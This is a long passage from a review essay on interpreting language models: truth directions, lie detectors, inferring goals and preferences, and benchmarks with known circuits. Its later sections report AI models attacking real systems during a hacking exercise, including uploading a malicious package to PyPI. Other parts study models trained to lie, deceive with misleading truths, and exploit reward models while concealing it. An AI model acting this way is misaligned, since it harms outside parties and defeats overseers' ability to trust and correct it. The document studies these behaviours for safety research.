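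Other people's beliefs are harder to exclude than a stray word, which researchers can remove from their data. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people think would help a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs are roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS usually agreed with a standard method that ignores consistency and picks out the direction of greatest variation. The consistency constraint therefore seems to have contributed little, although it was the reason for expecting CCS to find knowledge.

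### The word "not"

Labels alone don't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains probes on sentences labeled true or false. Both methods failed to generalize in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

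A probe would fail in this way if it had learned to detect whether the things a sentence mentions are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies the connection, so association is a good guide to truth only in sentences without "not".

### A direction that transfers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to separate truth from other properties of a sentence. The sentences were about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included negated or reversed versions. They also checked whether a probe might be detecting likely text instead of true text. For plain sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to the text. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country to follow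 "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

Larger models encoded truth in a more general way. In the model with 13 billion weights, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. We would expect this if the model had encoded which number was larger rather than whether the sentence was true. In the model with 70 billion weights, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance at telling true sentences from false ones on some datasets where truth and likelihood did not match.

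Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use such a direction. They gave the models two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE and a third to label, then shifted the activations at the end of the third along a direction found from sentences about cities. On their scale, 0 means the shift has no effect and 1 means the model treats a false sentence just as it treats true ones, or the reverse. In the largest model, the shift scored 0.81 when it pushed false sentences toward true and 0.95 when it pushed true sentences toward false.

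A direction found from likely and unlikely text that stated no facts still scored 0.68 and 0.27. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well, although likelihood and truth are closely correlated for these translations. They also asked the model to label sentences as true or false, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the same direction when it writes an essay or gives advice.

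Garg has since measured how accurately a classifier can label the sentences from their wording alone, which sets a floor for judging these probes. Wording helped little within most of the datasets, but on the number comparisons it gave an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's score of 0.99 there is almost no evidence about the model. A sentence containing "larger than ninety" is nearly always false if the numbers stop at ninety-nine, so a classifier can do well by learning which number words follow "than".

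The result is quite different when the training and test sentences come from different datasets. Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, where its accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 0.97 in the same test, closing about 94 percent of the gap between the wording classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy. When the training sentences were about cities and the test sentences were negated translations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

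Transfer is the stronger evidence because a shortcut would have to work on both sets of sentences. Knowing that "ninety" rarely follows "larger than" in a true sentence does not help decide whether the Spanish word "nariz" means "giraffe". The probes must have detected something that true number comparisons and true translations have in common. This could be truth or being commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate the two.

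### True for whom?

A conversation can also change what a truth direction seems to track. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

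This suggested that the probe had detected the answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to find a direction that tracked the facts even when the expected answers were reversed. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its ratings reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers to the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8 percent to zero.

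A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the ratings swung back and forth each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

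The direction may encode what is true according to the current speaker, which would make sense of these results. Someone who claims to be a god can still accept that sound does not travel through a vacuum, so the science questions would be unaffected. The confusion would then resemble the one between "black" and "mine" in Othello, because "true" and "true for this speaker" coincide when every training example has the same honest speaker. The direction fails the requirement of uniformity when described as encoding truth, but it might meet that requirement when described as encoding what is true for the speaker.

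The experiments did not test this reading directly, and they covered only a few conversations. The probe read activations after the answer had appeared, so we can't tell whether the encoded values influenced the answers. In separate tests, shifting activations along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. These reversals were weaker in a model with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so a check on a small model could easily miss them.

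### Lie detectors

To lie is to say something one believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires independent evidence of what a model believes. Researchers usually get this evidence from the model's other answers. In Liars' Bench, a dataset that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train probes, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model answers several related questions consistently, and finds that larger models are more consistent. Both approaches assume that a model says what it believes unless something pushes it to do otherwise. That is reasonable for plain facts, but less so for questions that a model answers differently depending on the role it is playing.

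In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. According to the paper, most earlier models that researchers had trained for such tests would fail this check.

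On the 13 trained liars, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a method that read the models' reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers count equally. That result is partly circular, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The selection doesn't explain the other detectors' drop as easily. A probe trained on examples of lying on request may have learned to detect the request instead of the lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

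Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception. A child who broke a vase might try to shift the blame by saying, truthfully, that the cat was on the table that morning. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

### Propositions or only concepts

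The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a more ambitious goal than finding a truth direction. He proposes "thought logging", in which a system would take a description of a network's computation and list as many of the network's propositional attitudes as possible as they change over time. Propositional attitudes are stances toward claims that can be true or false, such as believing or hoping that it will rain. A fuller log could also record the reasons for each attitude or the mechanism behind it. We have nothing like this for people, whose thoughts we infer mainly from what they do.

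A truth direction would supply only a small part of such a log. The researcher still chooses the sentence, and the probe shows at most whether the network marks it as true. Producing the log would also require finding the propositions and distinguishing those the network believes from those it wants to bring about.

A truth direction would also require the network to represent propositions. "Bob admires Alice" and "Alice admires Bob" contain the same concepts, so a network that encoded only which concepts were present could not distinguish them. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked the kind of structure that thoughts require. A successful probe does not refute their argument, because the probe may have assembled the proposition from pieces the network stores separately, just as a flexible probe can compute the color of an Othello disc.

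Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found more direct evidence of structure in 2023. When a language model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, the activations for "Bob" and "Peru" carry matching marks, and those for "Alice" and "Laos" carry a different matching pair. Whether this counts as encoding a proposition depends on the criterion. Under Harding's criterion of use, it depends mainly on whether later layers rely on the marks to work out who lives where. They could do so even if no single part of the network represents the whole claim. But the marks wouldn't show that the model believes the claim, since a model reading a novel also has to track where the characters live and can do so without believing that any of them exist.

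## Goals: what behaviour and internals can establish

A goal is neither true nor false, so researchers can't check it against the facts as they can a belief. They usually infer it from what a system does, but many different goals can lead to the same behavior. Evidence from inside a network can rule out some of these goals, but researchers still have to think of the candidates.

### The intentional stance

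Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can often predict that it will take an undefended queen. They treat the program as if it knew the rules and wanted to win, then work out what a sensible player would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief, and the same contrast applies to goals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make educated guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which partly depends on interpretation. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* places Dennett's own position between these views. How well the intentional stance predicts a system is objective, but only relative to a given observer.

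*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains the objective part with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells form shapes that travel across the grid. Tracking these shapes lets you predict the grid with far less information than listing every cell would take, and this saving is a mathematical fact. Beliefs and desires are real patterns in the same sense if they give short descriptions that predict what people do. A clear definition isn't enough to make something a real pattern. Dennett's "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as a center of gravity, but no science has a use for it.

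By this standard, we are justified in attributing a goal if it predicts behaviour more simply than its rivals. The observer still has to choose which behaviour to predict, what words to use, and how many errors to accept for a shorter description. Suppose a robot vacuum stops at its charger on 95 evenings out of 100. "It wants to recharge" is short but has five exceptions. "It wants to recharge unless the hall door is shut" might have none. If the charger stands under a lamp, "it seeks light" predicts what the vacuum does on those evenings equally well, and only moving the lamp would separate the two explanations.

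### One choice, three sets of preferences

A goal can remain uncertain even when the predictions are perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person in two parts. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

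p(R) = π

The observer knows only π. Suppose that someone who can have tea or coffee always takes tea.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Suppose three people always choose tea over coffee. The first prefers tea, the second prefers coffee but always chooses the drink they like less, and the third has no preference. Watching them for longer won't help us tell them apart, because all three will keep choosing tea. The third person's way of choosing doesn't depend on preferences, so it is compatible with any reward function, even one that strongly favours coffee.

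Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every pair that fits must generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table are almost as simple as the policy, because a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of them. For the first pair, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

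The explanation we want is longer because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, thinking about irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures human irrationality has to specify many such details. Even if we had the intended planner and reward, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner anti-rational would take only a few more lines, so simplicity could hardly distinguish the person's preferences from their opposite.

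This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair has the code "0" and everything else has a long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They proved that the unwanted pairs are simple, but argued only informally that the intended one is complex.

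Dennett's stance rules out the anti-rational reading because it assumes that the system acts roughly rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Assuming rationality alone still allows a reading in which a person values each action simply because it is the one they take. That goal fits the behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't give us a shorter description of it, because we have to know the choices before we can state the goal.

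Looking inside a system can settle part of the question. If it stores rewards and we change them to favour coffee, a rational chooser will switch from tea to coffee, while one with an indifferent planner will still take tea. This test can't rule out the anti-rational reading, because any change to R has a mirror image in −R. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for predicting a machine, since both readings make the same predictions, but it matters to anyone trying to give a person what they want, because one reading implies that the person wants tea and the other implies coffee.

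### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. It treats a system as an agent if the system would adapt its behavior to a change in how its actions affect the world. Suppose a mouse usually goes right, where there is cheese. If we move the cheese to the left and give the mouse time to learn, it goes left. A ball that rolls right because the floor slopes would still roll right after we moved the cheese.

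The method represents the situation as a causal graph. Some variables describe events, such as which way the mouse goes. Others, called mechanism variables, describe what governs those events, such as where the cheese tends to be and how the mouse tends to choose. One algorithm uses interventions to find which variables affect which. A second uses the result to label some variables as decisions and others as the utilities that agents pursue. Both algorithms have been proved correct, given the method's assumptions.

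Whether the algorithm finds an agent can depend on how the analyst draws the graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that it finds one in a model of the mouse with mechanism variables but not in a model without them, although the two models are essentially the same. The algorithm also assumes that some of the analyst's variables represent utilities.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead asks how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, more or less reliably, than by guessing at random. For a choice between two directions, the score in bits is

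average of log₂(predicted probability of the direction taken / 0.5)

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the best prediction has a probability of 1 and the score is 1 bit. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.8 × log₂1.6 + 0.2 × log₂0.4, or about 0.28 bits. At 50 percent, the score is 0. The measure therefore gives a degree of goal-directedness, while the earlier method gives only a yes or no.

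The analyst still supplies the utility function, or a set of utility functions to search. If the cheese is always in the same corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get equal scores. If the utility function can refer to the mouse's own movements, it can reward whatever the mouse does, and the rolling ball would also get the maximum score. The measure is informative only after the analyst has decided which outcomes could count as goals.

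### Targets and plans inside game-playing networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Its behaviour in those mazes was consistent with seeking either the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context.

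They then looked for the cheese's location in the network's activations. These form grids, called channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze, and eleven channels tracked it. The researchers could steer the network toward a different place by changing a single activation in one of these eleven channels. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations also changed which goal the network pursued.

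This is better evidence than watching the network run through mazes. A system that always went to the corner would not need the cheese's position, and one that had memorized routes wouldn't follow an edited marker. But several channels carried the same information, so after an edit to one, the others could still encode the cheese's real position. The researchers also knew to look for cheese, and could have missed an unnamed target in the remaining channels.

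A system can pursue a goal without planning how to reach it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a simulator of the game or a procedure for searching ahead.

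Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, how the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. They then tracked these readings as the network computed and saw routes form. This process closely resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time. When they changed the activations to encode other routes, the network's moves changed accordingly.

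One piece of evidence doesn't depend on the choice of probes. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before moving. We would expect this if the network used the time to improve a plan, but not if it only looked up a stored response. The probes were still needed to show what the plans contain, and the researchers knew from the rules what a plan had to achieve. For most language models, nobody has a comparable list of possible goals.

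### Do language models have preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in language models by asking 23 of them to choose between outcomes. The list had 500 entries, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility to every outcome so that

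P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Coin flips would produce cycles 25 percent of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have developed value systems, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

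Part of this structure is there by construction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. The scores it gives to "A" and "B" act as utilities. Even a network with random weights therefore has "utilities" for any one question, and only consistency across questions is evidence of anything more. The same paper found that preference cycles were rare in economic choices, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. But it treats indifference to irrelevant features as a separate property, which a model can lack even if its choices about money and risk are consistent.

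A system could also be consistent across questions simply because it ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound. Its preferences would never form a cycle, and probes could probably find its ranking. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out some superficial causes of consistency. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed them inside long software logs, and the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. These checks show that the ranking follows the meaning of the options, but they don't rule out a ranking by pleasantness, because pleasantness is part of that meaning.

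*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found much less stability when it tested claims that language models hold the values of particular cultures. The results changed with the format of the questions, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Questions about culture may be harder to answer consistently than questions about kayaks and poverty, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

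Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had the model choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. They then counted the cases in which the model's rate of choosing an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

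| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, contrary to the claim that coherence grows with scale. The test is hard to interpret in absolute terms because a single small dip counts as a failure, while an outcome that loses every comparison passes, since its rate stays at zero. Still, it shows that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't guarantee sensible choices when the outcomes change slightly.

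A stable ranking may also have no influence on anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

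| What the researchers compared | First entry judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation.

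Mazeika and colleagues' best reply is the last row, which shows that outcomes can affect how well models write. Three of the four sets of ranked outcomes were about saving lives in different groups. A model might prefer one group when forced to choose and still write equally well for either, just as a doctor with a favorite patient may treat all patients with the same care. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, but this is still a question about preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier experiment, whose supposed test of real choices used hypothetical cases. It has models choose between real tasks instead. For now, there is stronger evidence that models rank outcomes than that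 they pursue the ones they rank highly.

### The lesson of the apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells this history as a warning to researchers who study "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

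The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could talk, recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeats of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Terrace proposed that Nim just kept making signs for things he wanted until someone gave them to him. Earlier researchers had not tested alternatives like this, and the "water bird" they reported might have been separate signs for a lake and a bird.

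Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They argue that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in words such as "pretending" that the experiments don't justify. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had operated the web browser. In several experiments, researchers prompted a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then gave it a conflicting instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. The model may waver between the two, but nobody would call this scheming.

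They also doubt that there is a single answer to what a model wants, because prompts can make it play many roles. Playing a role convincingly does not show that the model shares the character's goals, just as playing a gangster does not show that an actor is willing to hurt people.

The researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticize have a good reply, which is that one clear case is enough to show that a model can deceive, and some of them describe their results as exactly that. A model playing a role can also do damage if it has access to real systems. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible, that the risk deserves attention, and that some studies already use proper controls. Their criticism applies mainly to claims about why models behave this way and how often they would do so without encouragement.

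### Explaining what a model did

In 2026 the question arose about four unstaged cases of unauthorized access that Anthropic investigated. The prompts for a hacking exercise said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

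As with tea and coffee, a model that means no harm but wrongly thinks its target is simulated may act the same way as one that knows the target is real and doesn't care. To tell such explanations apart, Anthropic's researchers returned to points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue many times.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet in about 1 percent of its steps. When other copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to be from real systems. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about its situation affected how it interpreted what it saw.

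Just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead with the upload in roughly 45 percent of runs with or without the signs. Anthropic took this as evidence of recklessness. When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

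These results also fit a model that proceeds as long as it judges a simulation likely. Such a model could still write that a target might be real. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people, the model answered that they might in 17 percent of runs with the added signs and 10 percent without, a difference within the margin of error. The signs may have changed the model's wording more than its estimate of how likely a simulation was.

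A third explanation is that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns followed. Neither a false belief nor indifference to harm would obviously produce this pattern.

The case of Claude Opus 4.7 was clearer, because its behavior depended much more on signs of permission than on signs that the target was real. The model had written that its target was a real company, so the question was whether it thought it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the figure, to 67 percent. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without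 altering anything. A direct instruction reduced it to zero.

An internal research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company's name, but it did so within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It always stopped when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and never stopped when the sentence said the environment was simulated. The inserted sentence may have worked partly as an instruction, so this doesn't prove that the model's own belief had the same effect. In another test, the researchers told the model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, and it always did so soon after losing its original target, which is hard to reconcile with a desire to attack for its own sake.

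Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to put the activations into words. At 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 of the explanations suggested that it was real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. To interpret that 19 percent, we would need to know how often such explanations appear in exercises that really are simulated. Other explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, because the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and the explanations may have described only that text.

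For the internal research model, the researchers made a comparison that could help separate these readings. They asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but continued, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalization. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. However, there were only 15 answers in which the model said no and did not continue. If the comparison relied mainly on those 15, we would expect fewer than one sign of rationalization at the same rate, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference.

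## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Anthropic's researchers had no independent record of why their models attacked outside systems, so they could only compare explanations. When people have designed a system, or trained it to work in a specified way, researchers can count how often a method finds the right explanation and how often it produces a convincing but wrong one. Simple tests of this kind use networks with random weights, or the artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from known directions. Other tests use whole mechanisms or hidden motives.

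### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, so the chip could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated each game as if it were an animal's behavior.

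Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these parts carry out a program one instruction at a time. None of the methods led to this description.

| Method | What it returned | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
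| Disable one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They perform simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are byproducts of the computation |
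| Test whether one region's past predicts another's future | A mixture of real and false influences | For example, the method missed a real influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarize all activity in six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Disabling transistors is an intervention, and its results were perfectly reliable. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped some games but not others. Calling one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once and the difference between two games doesn't correspond to any one of them. The wrong concepts came from the choice of games, which was made before the experiment began. Jonas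 and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

They warn against generalizing too freely from a processor to a brain, and the same caution applies to neural networks, which nobody designs part by part. They also note that someone who already had the right hypothesis about the chip could test it fairly easily. The main failure of the methods in the table was that they did not suggest that hypothesis.

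### Networks built from programs

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their tools on a network they fully understand. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the transformer weights compiled from them. It reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 percent of the programs it wrote behaved the same way as the originals. Many of its programs therefore passed a test of behavior without matching the original. Some of the differences may be trivial, such as the order of two independent steps, but a test of behavior can't show which ones are.

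Compiled networks also look very different from trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used each compiled network as a blueprint for training a more ordinary one. During training, the researchers made interchange interventions on matching parts of both networks and rewarded the new network for giving the same output as the blueprint. Parts with no counterpart in the blueprint could still influence the answer, so the researchers added a penalty whenever a swap in one of those parts changed the output. The resulting 86 networks have weights distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

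The circuit of such a network is known only for inputs from the task. On those inputs, the listed parts have the effects that the program predicts, and changing the other parts makes no difference. The other parts might matter on different inputs.

### How much of a circuit the methods find

Methods for finding circuits usually score each connection between parts of a network by its importance. A common way to grade these methods is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

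*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for finding circuits on a network with a known circuit for completing sentences with the right name. The best method scored 0.81. The most direct method, which swaps the activations on each connection and measures the effect, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from scoring connections at random. But on GPT-2 small, which was not built to contain a known circuit, the same method found the circuits that best reproduced the model's behavior on this task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the method too few examples, and that testing one connection at a time can miss the combined effects of several.

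*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on 16 networks with known circuits, with a median AUROC of about 0.95 for the best methods. But real connections are rare. If a network has 15 real connections and 247 false ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average real connection ranks below 5 percent of the false ones, or about 12 of them, so a list of the top 15 could contain many mistakes.

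Tan and colleagues checked this by letting each method report no more connections than the true circuit has. These are the medians for five of the methods.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Reported connections that are real | Real connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections directly | 71% | 56% |
| EAP | Estimates each effect from gradients | 60% | 59% |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several steps | 58% | 58% |
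| Graph Circuit Learning | Learns from other networks with known circuits | 53% | 46% |
| Edge-wise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections preserve behavior | 50% | 47% |

The methods do far better than chance, since the true circuit typically makes up only 5.7 percent of a network. But even the best missed over 40 percent of the real connections, and 30 to 50 percent of the connections they reported were wrong.

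Checking whether a circuit reproduces the network's behavior might not reveal these errors. Subnetwork probing found fewer than half of the real connections, but it ranked second among the eight methods tested at preserving behavior. That ranking averages over circuits of many sizes, up to the whole network, so it doesn't show how well any particular small circuit did. Still, Tan and colleagues point out that a circuit can preserve behavior without containing the real connections.

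Evidence from ordinary language models is consistent with this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and score find different sets of attention heads for the name task, and that none finds the whole circuit earlier researchers described. Combining methods may help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that doing so was among the most effective strategies in a competition based on MIB.

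### The audit of a hidden objective

Goals are very different from circuits for small tasks. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

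*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams in the study identified the objective partly by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active. The study also introduced a way to question such a model indirectly by having it write the user's next message. In that role, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

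This is better evidence about goals than a successful probe, because the teams had to come up with the objective themselves. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The teams also had several tools, so we can't tell from their success how much the SAEs added beyond what questioning the model would have revealed.

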